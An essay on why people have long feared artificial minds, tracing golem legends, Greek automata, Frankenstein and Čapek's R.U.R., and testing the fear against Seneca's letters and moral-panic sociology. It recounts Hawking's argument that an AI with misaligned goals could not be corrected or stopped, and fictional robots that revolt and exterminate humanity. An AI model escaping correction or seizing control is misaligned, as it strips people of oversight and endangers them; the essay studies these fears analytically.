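# Why thinkers keep fearing artificial minds, from the golem to AI

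## The claim that the fear is an old one, and Seneca's test for fears

For at least two centuries, writers, scientists and philosophers have warned that a created mind, meaning a being or machine that humans make and that acts with some intelligence of its own, could turn on its makers. In Jewish legend, the created mind is the golem, a clay figure brought to life by mystical incantations. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), it is a creature that a student puts together in secret. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek staged a revolt of artificial workers in 1921. Mathematicians took up the theme around the middle of the century, when they had actual computers to think about. Since 2023, some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said publicly that the technology could be an existential threat, one that could end humanity or permanently destroy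 its prospects.

Many people conclude from this history that thinking machines cannot be the cause of the fear, since people felt it before any existed, and that the latest alarm repeats an old story. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2023) argued more carefully that today's perils may well be new but the anxiety is not. The columnist traced it to earlier stories including the golem and the sorcerer's apprentice, a tale Goethe popularised long before Walt Disney did. In Harper's (2024), the novelist Benjamín Labatut instead called the AI apocalypse "a new fear" produced by great technical advances. Yet to describe it he went back to the 1960s and to Frank Herbert, who wrote *Dune* and imagined a war between humanity and a god of machine-logic when computers ran on punch cards and were not connected to one another. The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because Labatut's point is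 that people now have a reason to take the old plot seriously that Herbert's first readers lacked.

### Three claims in one

The strongest form of the sceptical reading holds that intellectuals periodically fix on a created mind as humanity's Nemesis, the punishment it deserves. The imagined material has changed from clay to flesh, factory parts and software, but in nearly every version the servant disobeys, the maker loses control and ruin follows. On this view, a story that stays the same while the technology changes completely cannot owe much to the technology. It must come from the people who tell it, perhaps from their religion, their guilt or their worries about their own standing. Every earlier generation that heard the warning survived, so the present one should expect to survive too.

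This argument is serious because it gives a single cause for what would otherwise look like a long run of coincidences. But it combines three claims: that the fear recurs, that causes other than evidence explain it, and that it is mistaken. Each needs its own proof, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the other two.

A recurring fear may be a superstition or a response to a lasting danger, and its recurrence alone does not show which. People around the eastern Mediterranean have feared earthquakes for as long as anyone has kept records, because the ground keeps shaking. A fear of something that has not happened yet may also recur because the same thought occurs to anyone who considers the matter, in any century. Anyone who plans to keep a lion will think about the cage, and anyone who imagines making something cleverer than themselves may wonder how they would stop it.

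The claim about hidden causes is harder to pin down. A writer on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, for example, is struck by how closely the feared superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) resembles a self-assertive streak in human intelligence. According to the writer, this streak has already taken over and directs people's thoughts even as they plan countermeasures against the machine. If this is right, it would explain why people picture a computer that fights to stay plugged in, but it wouldn't show whether any given computer would do so.

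Explanations of this kind have some force. If people would have been afraid whether or not there was any danger, their fear is not evidence of danger. But such explanations are not evidence of safety, and they need evidence of their own, which their proponents do not always provide. In *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), the sociologist David Garland reports a complaint by the criminologist Paul Rock that studies of public alarm often fail to show that the background anxieties they invoke exist, or that these anxieties, rather than the thing people complained about, produced the alarm.

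The remaining claim is that the fear is mistaken, which only facts about created minds can settle. Proving the fear mistaken would not establish the claim about hidden causes, since people can reason well from the evidence they have and still be wrong.

### Punishment and control

Nemesis was the Greek goddess who punished hubris, the insolent pride of mortals who overstep their limits. Calling a created mind humanity's Nemesis therefore implies that it is not only dangerous but also a punishment its makers bring on themselves by overreaching.

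The Greeks told a story in which a made being serves as retribution. Adrienne Mayor, whose book *Gods and Robots* (2018) traces such legends, recounts it in *Fear of AI is an old, old story*. In the poet Hesiod's version, Zeus wanted to punish humans for accepting the gift of fire, so he commissioned Hephaestus, the god of smiths, to build an artificial woman, Pandora, and sent her to earth with a jar full of miseries. Her story doesn't fit the fear of a rebellious machine well, because she does what Zeus commissioned her to do. The humans who suffer neither built nor controlled her.

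An essayist in Palladium finds the fear of technology elsewhere in the myths, in Icarus, whose wings melt when he flies too near the sun, and in Hephaestus himself, who is lame and cannot leave his workshop. The essayist treats the lameness as a metaphor for what happens to those who embrace technology too much, but also mentions that blacksmiths of the time often went lame because their work exposed them to arsenic. In the metaphor, the smith suffers because he went too far, whereas arsenic poisons smiths regardless of how ambitious they are.

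The modern argument about control works like the arsenic example. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the history website Brewminate, reasoned that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that if those goals do not match human ones, humans are in trouble. This argument doesn't require malice in the machine, an offended god, or a judgment about whether humanity deserves the trouble, which nobody can investigate. It requires three things to be true: that machines can become so capable, that their goals can differ from what people want, and that people could not then correct or stop them. Engineers can investigate all three.

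One way to tell a story of punishment from an argument about control is to change the maker's character and see whether the ending changes. Nemesis punishes arrogance, so a humble maker has nothing to fear from her, but in Hawking's argument a humble maker who gets the goals wrong is in as much trouble as an arrogant one. The remedy for retribution is to give up the ambition, whereas a problem of control calls for better design, supervision and a means of shutting the machine down, or for waiting until those exist. Actual warnings often mix the two, and a writer with a good argument about control may still bring in Pandora or Icarus, which makes the argument neither stronger nor weaker.

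### What a moral panic is

People who think an alarm excessive often call it a moral panic, meaning a burst of public fear out of proportion to the harm. Sociologists use the term more strictly. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British outcry over the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose disturbances at seaside towns in 1964 drew heavy press coverage. On his definition, a panic starts when a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The condition then disappears, recedes for a while or gets worse. Cohen called the people cast as villains in a panic folk devils.

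Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later reduced the idea to five criteria, which Garland lists. There must be concern about some conduct, hostility towards the people who engage in it, and broad consensus that the threat is real. The reaction must also be disproportionate to the threat, and volatile, meaning that it flares up suddenly and can die down just as fast.

Fear of a created mind does not fit these criteria well. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and Cohen thought that the best folk devils were soft targets with little power, which describes neither a superhuman machine nor the wealthy companies that might build one. The criterion of volatility is even harder to meet. Cohen wrote in 2002, in an introduction to his book's third edition, that a "permanent moral panic" is an oxymoron because a panic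 is by definition temporary. A fear that has lasted two hundred years therefore cannot be a moral panic, though particular outbursts of it might be. Anyone who calls the fear of AI both ancient and a moral panic needs to say which outburst they mean.

Cohen also set "techno-anxieties" about nuclear, chemical and ecological dangers apart from moral panics proper. Garland similarly distinguishes moral panics, which involve disapproval of a moral threat, from what sociologists call risk-society issues, which involve fearful uncertainty about a material hazard. He adds that the line blurs when an argument about a hazard turns into a judgment on a way of life. By this measure, the dread of Nemesis concerns a moral threat, while Hawking's argument concerns a material hazard.

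Disproportion matters most, though. Goode defines it as the gap between the harm a behaviour threatens and the concern it generates, and he tests the idea on the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chairman of New Jersey's drug study commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam war. The following year the journal *Science* printed a study that linked the drug to chromosome damage. News of the study spread nationwide, but a careful refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention. Goode could call this reaction disproportionate because he could compare it with the harm LSD did to its users and the harm alcohol, which worried far fewer people at the time, did to drinkers.

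Critics of the concept object that nobody can measure harm and concern on one scale. Goode answers that these critics rely on that very comparison when they call the concern about LSD a rational response to a real danger. He seems to be right about drugs. Cohen makes the same point with an invented case. If some 200 people a year obtain asylum on false claims, simple counting shows that talk of a country flooded with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion.

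Nobody can count the harm done by a machine that doesn't exist yet. Garland observes that disputes about proportion become intractable when they concern the size of a potential threat as well as actual conduct. So a critic who calls the fear of AI a moral panic needs an independent estimate of how dangerous AI is. Goode offers clues that require no estimate, such as false atrocity stories, freak outcomes that reporters present as typical, and a vocabulary of plagues and epidemics. These are good clues to overheated talk, but people talk that way about real dangers too.

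Cohen warned that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the thing people fear is unreal, and he also wrote at length about denial, the failure to react when people should. Garland tells the story of Philip Jenkins, a scholar of panics who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet, but his research convinced him that he was wrong, and he ended up trying to raise public concern about it.

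### Seneca's two letters

The idea that fears outrun reality is much older than sociology. In *On Groundless Fears*, the thirteenth of his letters to his friend Lucilius, from about AD 63, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that more things are likely to frighten people than to crush them, and that "we suffer more often in imagination than in reality" (trans. Richard Gummere). Stoics like Seneca held that the things that make people groan are beneath notice, but in this letter he sets that doctrine aside and speaks, as he puts it, in a milder style.

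Seneca finds three faults in the way people fear: they enlarge their pain, anticipate it or invent it. Some things, he wrote, torment them more than they should, some before they should, and some when they should not torment them at all.

Seneca postpones the question of exaggerated fears because he and Lucilius would not agree on what counts as a trifle. Some men laugh while being flogged, and others wince at a box on the ear. Sociologists have the same problem when they judge whether a fear is disproportionate, because a fear is too large only in comparison with some agreed size of the harm.

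Seneca has a procedure for anticipated and invented troubles. He advises the reader to ask first whether anything is wrong today and, if the trouble lies in the future, to "consider whether your proofs of future trouble are sure". He complains that most people skip this step and behave like soldiers who abandon their camp because stampeding cattle have raised a cloud of dust. They do not ask who started a rumour or whether he made it up, and they treat what is likely as though it had already happened. They also judge an enemy by how far he might go in anger, when they should ask how angry he is. People make the same mistake about created minds when they raise an alarm based only on what a powerful machine could do. A sound argument must also give some reason to expect that the machine would do it.

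Seneca then gives a different kind of advice. When everything is in doubt, he tells Lucilius, "believe what you prefer", and lean toward hope even if the reasons for fear are stronger. He offers this to relieve one man's distress, not as a rule for finding out what is true, and it would be absurd as such a rule. Lucilius gains nothing by suffering early, and hoping for the best at least gives him some peace before the suffering arrives. A town council deciding whether to pay for a fire watch is in a different position, because its belief affects what happens and other people are harmed if it is wrong. How often fears prove false is also a separate matter from how much harm a true one does. Seneca's last consolation is to let the worst come, since the hemlock ennobled Socrates. This does not apply to a danger that would kill everyone, because no one would be left to admire the dead as people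 admired Socrates.

A year or two later, in Letter 91, Seneca wrote about his friend Liberalis, who was badly shaken by the news that fire had destroyed Lyons in one night. Liberalis had trained himself to meet the misfortunes he thought he might have to fear, and this was not among them. Seneca does not blame him, noting that fire had damaged many cities but had never before annihilated one. Nothing in that record gave Liberalis reason to fear the loss of a whole city, yet Lyons perished, Seneca tells Lucilius, in less time than he needs to report it. Seneca concludes that people should consider "not what is wont to happen, but what can happen", and should picture in advance the greatest evil possible.

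This seems to conflict with Letter 13, where he warned that life is not worth living for those who indulge their fears to the fullest. The two letters are compatible if dreading the worst is different from rehearsing it. Seneca argues against dread in Letter 13, and in Letter 91 he recommends deliberately rehearsing disaster to remove its shock. His aim in both is composure, and he says little about prevention. He expects the citizens to rebuild Lyons better and more securely, but he advises Liberalis to accept fate because everything that mortals build will fall.

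Still, apart from its consolation, Letter 91 shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety when the hazard is of a new kind or size. "No fire has ever destroyed a whole city" was true until the night a fire destroyed one, and "every earlier generation outlived this warning" could fail in the same way.

In Letter 91, Seneca also explains disaster without Nemesis. Fortune sometimes "summons our own hands against us", he writes, and punishment falls on the most innocent, so people can cause their own ruin without deserving it. Labatut used nearly the same image in Harper's when he warned that people might bring about, "with our own hands", a future that has no place for them.

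### Questions to put to an alarm

Seneca's three faults can also be used to judge past fears. A fear was exaggerated if the danger was real but smaller than people believed, early if the danger was real but further off, and groundless if there was no such danger. A fear may also have been sound, which a reader of Letter 13 alone might forget. Choosing among these verdicts requires knowing who was afraid, what exactly they feared, what grounds they had, and what happened afterwards.

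The same alarm can get more than one verdict under Seneca's test, since a person may be right about the kind of danger and badly wrong about its date. Fearing a danger early is also less of a fault than Seneca makes it. He objects that it makes us suffer before we have to, but someone who can act on the danger may need the warning decades ahead, because one that came with the danger would be of little use.

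Whether people had good reasons for their fear or calm is also a separate question from whether events proved them right. Liberalis had a respectable reason for his calm and was wrong, while a soldier who ran from a dust cloud on the one day it hid an army would have been right for a poor reason. The fair way to judge their reasons is by what they could have known at the time.

The outcome of a warning may be hard to interpret, especially when nothing happens. It may have been a false alarm, which is a warning of serious harm that proves mistaken, or it may have moved people to act and so averted the harm. Someone counting carelessly will confuse the two. Some alarms also have no outcome yet. Seneca reassured Lucilius that the dangers he dreaded "certainly have not yet come", but this is true of every future event, including those that do come. Until the outcome is known, people can examine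 only the grounds for the alarm.

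## The golem and Frankenstein: how the made servant became a threat

Homer described several beings with created minds more than 2,500 years ago. Most of the made beings in Greek myth do their jobs well, and the characters who live with them show no sign of worry. Yet people who call the fear of a created mind ancient usually start with the Greeks.

### Talos, Pandora and the golden attendants

Hephaestus built most of the artificial servants in Greek myth. Introducing her own book in Rorotoko's *Gods and Robots* (2019), Adrienne Mayor lists gates of heaven that open by themselves, driverless carts that bring the gods their ambrosia, and Golden Maidens who have minds and all the knowledge of the gods. Anything that knew so much would count as a superintelligence today. Yet in the *Iliad* the maidens help their lame master walk, and Homer never hints that they might want to do anything else.

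The *Odyssey* describes ships that sail without captain or rowers. They carry charts of the known world and need only be given a destination, and one of them takes Odysseus safely home. Aristotle cited Hephaestus's devices in his discussion of slavery, remarking that masters would not need slaves if tools could do their own work. Engineers in Alexandria later built real automata, including, as Mayor notes in Rorotoko, mechanical servants that poured wine.

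Talos, a bronze giant, is more frightening. Stanford News (2019) reports from an interview with Mayor that he marched around Crete three times a day and hurled boulders at approaching ships. He also hugged his victims against his red-hot chest. A tube from his head to his foot carried ichor, the life-fluid of the gods. In the *Argonautica*, an epic of the third century BC, the sorceress Medea destroys him by removing a bolt at his ankle so that the ichor runs out. One vase painter showed the dying giant shedding a tear. Strangers had good reason to fear Talos, but he never turned on the Cretans.

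Pandora did far more harm than Talos, but both did what they were made to do. Mayor reads these myths as warnings about the consequences of making artificial life, much like modern dystopian films, though she does not claim that they directly influenced modern technology. If they are warnings, they are about what a powerful owner might do with an obedient creation. They contain little of the fear that a creation will escape its owner.

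The closest ancient story to that of a runaway servant appears in *The Lover of Lies*, a satire by the second-century AD writer Lucian. A character boasts that he once overheard a spell for making a pestle fetch water. He did not know how to stop it, so he chopped it in two and then had two water carriers. Goethe based "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" on this story. Lucian was mocking people who believe such tales, and his pestle shows no mind of its own. A darker version may have been lost. Sophocles wrote tragedies about Talos and Pandora, and neither survives.

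### The golem as a work of piety

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something unformed. The first artificial man in Jewish tradition appears in a short passage of the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and lore. The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) includes a translation. Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him, and tells him to return to his dust. Two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and by doing so create a calf, which they eat.

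Rava's man does nothing except fail to speak. His story appears in the Talmud as support for Rava's claim that the righteous could create a world if they wished. In *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to a museum exhibition, Peter Schäfer finds irony in the passage and thinks the calf dinner makes human fantasies of omnipotence look absurd. Nobody in the story is afraid on either reading. Later rabbinic writers took little interest in the story, according to *Brave New Golems* in the Jewish Review of Books.

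In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in the Rhineland turned the creation of a golem into a rite. They shaped a figure from unworked soil, then walked around it reciting combinations of Hebrew letters and the name of God to bring it to life. To return it to the earth, they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, found no early source that mentioned a practical use for a golem. He thought the mystics valued the rite as an ecstatic experience that marked the culmination of their studies.

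In *Golems and God*, Moshe Idel disagrees with Scholem on several points but supports him on this one, since he finds no emphasis on practical uses before the seventeenth-century legends. The rite's hazards came from the recitation. Sefaria's *What is a Golem?* quotes Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic, who warned that anyone who mispronounced the letter assigned to a limb would have that limb displaced in his own body.

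Religious unease about making people is much older than the dangerous golem. Idel distinguishes the wish to imitate God, which honours him, from the suspicion that a successful maker becomes God's rival. He dates that suspicion in Jewish thought to the early Middle Ages, apparently under the influence of an Arabic source, though some Jewish mystics rejected it. His clearest example of hubris comes from outside Judaism. Simon Magus, a magician and villain in early Christian writings, supposedly boasted that he had made a boy out of air. He considered this nobler than God's work because God had used earth. Simon then turned the boy back into air, and the boy took no revenge. In a Jewish legend about the sage Ben Sira, the golem itself warns against idolatry and demands its own death.

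The idea that the maker was overreaching developed separately from the idea that the servant might escape control. Pious writers worried about overreach for centuries while the golem remained harmless in the stories.

### The golem that grew

In the fifteenth century, German Jews began telling stories about golems that did chores, and by the seventeenth such stories were common. After golems became servants, the stories began to portray them as dangerous. The earliest examples Scholem found were legends about Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583.

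Even there it seems to have been a later addition. A Polish kabbalist who wrote between about 1630 and 1650 had heard from several respectable people that Elijah's creature did hard work for him for a long time. In the kabbalist's account, Elijah then removed the holy name from its neck and it turned to dust, but the kabbalist does not say why Elijah did this.

By 1674 the golem had become a danger to its maker. *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011) summarises a version of the story from a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, printed that year. The golem is a household servant that comes alive when its maker writes *emet*, the Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. It keeps growing bigger and stronger. To stop it, the maker rubs out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". One maker, Elijah, could no longer reach the letter because his golem had grown so tall, so he ordered it to bend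 down and take off his boots. When he rubbed out the letter, the heavy golem fell on him and crushed him.

This golem never disobeys, and it bends down when Elijah tells it to. Elijah dies because he put the means of stopping it on a part of its body that was rising out of his reach, and he had to stand underneath to use it. A humbler rabbi with the same golem would have died the same way, so the story of the first deadly golem is about control, even though religious writers had long associated golem-making with pride.

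Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi descended from Elijah, heard a different version from his father. In it, Elijah feared that the growing golem would destroy the world, and the golem scarred his face while he was removing the name. This may be the earliest golem story in which anyone fears an existential threat, but Emden mentions it only as an aside. He and his father gave more attention to whether a golem could count towards the ten men required for Jewish communal prayer, and decided that it could not.

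### Prague, and a golem on the right side

The best-known golem legend is about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609. Nothing from his lifetime connects him with a golem. Scholem supposed that storytellers transferred the legend from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the earliest known version of the Loew legend to a novel that Seligmann Kohn published in 1834.

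Leopold Weisel's 1847 version of the legend became the standard one. As Gantt Gurley describes it in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, the rabbi needs someone to chop wood, fetch water and sweep, so he makes a man of clay and brings him to life with a slip of paper that bears God's name. He takes the paper out each Sabbath. One Sabbath he forgets or is too late, and the golem goes into a frenzy. The rabbi has to trick it to remove the paper, and he promises never to do such a thing again.

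Gurley thinks the story reflects a community's worry about a leader with too much power, who overreached when he imitated divine creation. The rabbi's promise supports this reading. But the rabbi commits the same forbidden act every week, and nothing goes wrong until he forgets the paper. A reader could equally conclude that control of a dangerous servant should not depend on one man's memory.

The earliest known Prague version of the golem legend appeared sixteen years after *Frankenstein*, but people often claim that the legend influenced the novel. The historian Stephen Mihm wrote in the Taipei Times that a destructive golem from early nineteenth-century Prague "likely informed" it, and Schäfer states outright that Frankenstein's monster is based on the golem legend. Neither offers any evidence. Shelley could have come across the older Polish story, since the folklorist Jacob Grimm published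 a short account of it in 1808, but we don't have to assume that she did.

In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a book of stories that recast the golem as a defender of Prague's Jews against the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for their rituals. *Golem Revival* (2008), in the magazine Humanities, explains that he presented the book as an old manuscript by Rabbi Loew's son-in-law but had invented the stories himself. The National Library of Israel describes the book as detective fiction, with the golem as its master's loyal sidekick. The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew* points out that the book's first readers would have remembered a notorious blood-libel case near Prague from a decade earlier.

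Some readers took the book for history. *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (Leiman, 2010) examines six "proofs" that Rabbi Loew really made a golem, which a rabbinic journal had printed in reply to a Brooklyn rabbi. The Brooklyn rabbi had said that Rosenberg was the first to suggest that Loew made one, but the 1834 novel shows that this was also wrong.

Rosenberg, a Jewish writer who wanted a protector, would have been unlikely to choose a golem if it had always stood for the fear of created minds. His readers had more to fear from their neighbours than from a golem. By the time the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the golem to warn about machines, the tradition included both dangerous golems and protective ones.

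### Frankenstein and the companion

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is the first of these stories in which the created mind has reasons for turning on its maker and explains them at length. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt in Bavaria, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He builds a man some eight feet tall with materials from charnel houses, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. When the creature opens its eyes, Victor finds it hideous and runs out of the room. He wakes later to see it at his bedside, holding out a hand, and runs again. The next day he is delighted to find that it has gone.

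The creature hides in a hovel beside a cottage and learns to speak and read by watching the family who live there. At night he secretly gathers their firewood. He introduces himself first to the blind father, who receives him kindly, but the son comes home and beats the creature. Later he pulls a girl out of a river, and a man shoots him. Then he meets Victor's young brother, strangles him, and plants evidence that gets an innocent servant executed. He tells Victor that he was "benevolent and good" and that misery made him "a fiend."

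The creature asks Victor for a companion of his own kind and promises to go away with her to the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but when he has half finished her, on a remote island in the Orkneys, he starts to think about what could follow. She might be far more malignant than her mate. She has promised nothing, and may refuse to honour an agreement made before she existed. The pair may hate each other. Even if they do leave Europe, they may have children, and "a race of devils" could then put the survival of the human species in doubt. Victor asks himself whether he has the right to impose that risk on all later generations for the sake of his own peace. He tears the body apart while the creature watches through the window.

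This argument rests on what Victor knows of the creature's strength and endurance, his ignorance of what the companion would want, and the fact that nobody could supervise the couple in South America. It doesn't depend on a god or on the inventor's pride. Hawking later made an argument with the same structure about machines, with runaway software in place of children.

Victor's reasoning also has weaknesses. Seneca complained of people who judge an enemy by how far he might go, and Victor judges the companion this way before she has done anything. He never considers making her unable to bear children. But the only such being he knows has killed a child, and he is weighing one creature's loneliness against the safety of all humanity. We never learn whether he was right, because the companion never lives. In revenge for her destruction, the creature murders Victor's closest friend and then,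 on Victor's wedding night, his bride.

### Forbidden knowledge or failed responsibility

Many readers take *Frankenstein* as a story of Nemesis, in which Victor learns what humans should not know and suffers for it. Victor encourages this reading when he tells Walton, the explorer who rescues him in the Arctic, to learn from his example how dangerous it is to acquire knowledge. The subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, recalls the Titan whom Zeus punished for giving humans fire. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley wrote that any human attempt to imitate the Creator's mechanism would have "supremely frightful" effects.

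The creature gives a different explanation, that Victor made him and then walked away. The 1818 title page supports this view with lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks whether he ever requested his Maker to mould him from clay. In Mihm's similar summary in the Taipei Times, the creature learns to speak, read poetry and understand human feelings, but people see only a monster, so he eventually turns on his creator.

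Most of the plot suggests that the story would have ended differently if Victor had been just as ambitious but had stayed with his creature. The creature turns violent after particular rejections, and as late as his request for a companion he offers to keep the peace. This supports the reading that blames Victor's neglect over the one that blames the knowledge itself.

The experiment itself is still partly to blame. The blind man is kind to the creature only because he cannot see it, so even a devoted Victor could not have protected it from everyone else's horror. Rejection also doesn't fully explain why the creature strangles a child, since many people endure rejection without killing anyone. Making a being that strong and conspicuous creates a problem that good parenting may not solve.

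Victor himself doesn't hold consistently to the first reading. As he is dying, he says he doesn't think his past conduct deserves blame. He admits he owed the creature what happiness he could provide, but thinks he owed more to his fellow humans. He advises Walton to avoid ambition, then reflects that someone else may succeed where he failed.

### Canning's use of the monster

In March 1824, six years after *Frankenstein* was published, the British foreign secretary, George Canning, used the novel in an argument about slavery. He was presenting the House of Commons with a plan to improve the condition of slaves in Trinidad by stages. The plan banned the whipping of women, encouraged marriage, provided religious instruction and a savings bank, and allowed slaves to buy their freedom. Thomas Fowell Buxton, an opponent of slavery, had proposed the quicker route of freeing the slaves' children.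 He interrupted Canning to make clear that he was not asking for the immediate release of the slaves themselves.

Canning welcomed the disclaimer but still attacked immediate emancipation. He told the House that an enslaved African had the strength of a man but only the intellect of a child. Freeing him suddenly, Canning argued, would be like raising up the creature in "the splendid fiction of a recent romance", which he did not name. In his telling, the maker gives the creature a giant's strength but cannot give it a sense of right and wrong, and then "recoils from the monster which he has made".

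Canning also changed Shelley's story. Her creature works out right and wrong for himself, from books and from the family in the cottage, and argues about them better than Victor does. Victor withholds company from him. Canning kept the creature's strength but left out the mind, which made the comparison fit his racist premise. He offered the House no evidence for that premise.

There were real grounds for fearing violence in the colonies. Canning alluded to "unfortunate occurrences" in Demerara, where slaves had risen the year before, and to St Domingo, where they had overthrown French rule and founded Haiti. His allusions strongly support scholars who think the fear of machines is really a fear of revolt. But those slaves had risen against slavery, so the revolts were at least as good an argument for ending it quickly.

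Canning's fear looks groundless on Seneca's scale. Unlike any golem legend, his warning was a forecast that events could test. Parliament passed an act to abolish colonial slavery in 1833. Most colonies then kept former slaves in a compulsory apprenticeship for several years, but Antigua freed everyone at once in 1834, and the havoc Canning had predicted did not follow. Jamaica's great rising had come at the end of 1831, while slavery was still in force. Canning himself complained in 1824 that the colonial assemblies had been far from conciliatory in receiving gradual reforms, which weakens the possible defence that ten years of such reforms had made a peaceful emancipation possible.

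### What a story can be evidence of

It is hard to say who, apart from Canning, was afraid, because people tell frightening stories about things they do not expect to happen. In the preface to *Frankenstein*, which he wrote in his wife's name, Percy Shelley mentioned that Erasmus Darwin and some German physiologists thought bringing such a creature to life was not impossible, but denied having any serious faith in the idea. Elijah of Vilna, a leading rabbi of the eighteenth century, did believe in golems. According to Scholem, he told a pupil that he had begun to make one as a boy but stopped because of a vision, and he did not mention any fear that the golem would attack him.

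None of these people had a created mind to examine. The wine-pouring servants of Alexandria worked by clever plumbing. Arnold could report what Polish Jews said about golems, but neither he nor they could watch one grow, so his letter is not evidence of how a made servant would behave. The letter also contained no prediction, and there was no golem to pose a danger, so the golem does not belong on a list of false alarms.

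The legends are better evidence of how old the fear is. Their plots have varied, though a sceptic might say that only the material has changed. The maidens of the *Iliad* are obedient, Rava's man is silent, and Rosenberg's golem is a bodyguard. Servants that escape their maker's control are rare before the seventeenth century, and the first to rebel for its own reasons appears in Shelley's *Frankenstein* in 1818. That is still earlier than any computer, so the sceptic is right that the fear did not begin with thinking machines.

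A story can also work as a thought experiment. Readers can see that Elijah should have written the word where he could always reach it, even if no golem ever existed. Whether anyone would ever build a servant that outgrew its maker was an engineering question that no engineer in 1818 could have begun to answer.

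## "R.U.R." and the extinction fears of the 1920s

In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, a play named after a company, Rossum's Universal Robots, that makes artificial people by the hundred thousand and ships them worldwide. Elijah of Chelm and Victor Frankenstein had each made one creature, by hand and in private. Jana Horáková's *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn* (2006), a Czech study of how the robots changed over 85 years, records that amateurs in Hradec Králové performed the play on 2 January 1921, three weeks before the National Theatre in Prague did. By the end of 1924 it had reached New York, London, Vienna, Berlin, Paris and Tokyo.

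The play also introduced the word "robot". In *Prove You're Not a Robot*, Jonathan Bolton (2024) retells Čapek's account of its origin. Čapek wanted to call his artificial workers *Labori* but thought it sounded bookish. His brother Josef, who was painting, muttered through the brush in his mouth that he should call them robots. Nobody knows how Josef came up with the word, but it is clearly related to *robota*, an old Czech term for hard work and for the labour that serfs owed their lords.

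### Workers by the vat

The factory stands on a remote island. It has vats that each hold material for a thousand robots, mills that spin nerves and intestines, and an assembly line. The robots look human and have excellent memories, but according to the company's head of psychology they have no will, no passions and no soul. Now and then a robot stops work and gnashes its teeth. The managers consider this a malfunction and send it to the crusher.

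Harry Domin, who runs the company, wants to free everyone from labour. People do stop working, and for reasons the play leaves open, they also stop having children. Shareholders demand more robots, and governments start to build robot armies.

An act of kindness does much to cause the revolt. Domin's wife, Helena, believes the robots have souls, so she persuades a scientist to alter some of them to let their souls develop, according to the plot summary in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. One of these robots, Radius, has the largest brain in the world, and Helena sends him to the library to read everything. He tells her that he wants no master and would like to be "master over others". She saves him from destruction anyway, and he later leads the uprising. The robots declare humanity their enemy and kill everyone except Alquist, an engineer who has always respected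 manual work.

The victorious robots will die out too, because Helena has burned the only copy of the formula for making them, and the existing ones will wear out in about twenty years. In the last act two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek added to the older stories the idea that people could lose control gradually, through purchases that each make sense to the buyer. Nobody in the play decides to hand the world over to robots. Domin wants to abolish drudgery, the shareholders want more output, the governments want soldiers, and Helena wants fair treatment for the robots. By the time Domin has reason to doubt his robots, they are already working, and under arms, all over the world, so he can't simply destroy them as Victor Frankenstein did his second creature.

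### What Čapek was afraid of

In a London Saturday Review passage quoted in John Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Čapek explained that the two Rossums who founded the company stand for two kinds of scientist. Old Rossum, a nineteenth-century materialist, wants to make a man out of a "foolish and obstinate wish" to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum doesn't care about God and treats science as a means of industrial production. His business leads to the catastrophe, although old Rossum would fit well in a story about Nemesis.

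Čapek also complained in the Saturday Review that critics had paid too much attention to the robots, and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He did say there that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", which sounds like a warning about runaway machines.

His other remarks support this. In a theatre magazine in 1922 he traced the play to Taylorism, the management system that breaks a job into timed movements to raise output. Later he described the robot as a golem made by mass production, and said he had noticed the resemblance only after finishing the play. A robot in the play does the work of two and a half men and wants nothing for itself, which is roughly what a strict Taylorist would want from an employee. The war had also combined people and machines more literally. *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, in Engelsberg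 Ideas, describes streets and factories full of amputees with newly developed artificial limbs.

The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, thinks that Čapek most feared grand schemes to remake the world. Domin has such a scheme, and Alquist tells him it is better to lay one brick than to make overly grandiose plans. Klíma connects this fear with the First World War, after which many of Čapek's friends adopted revolutionary slogans that he distrusted. Klíma's reading also fits Čapek's later novels, though he may side with Alquist more firmly than Čapek does in the play. Bolton points out that Čapek lets several characters explain events and gives none of them the last word.

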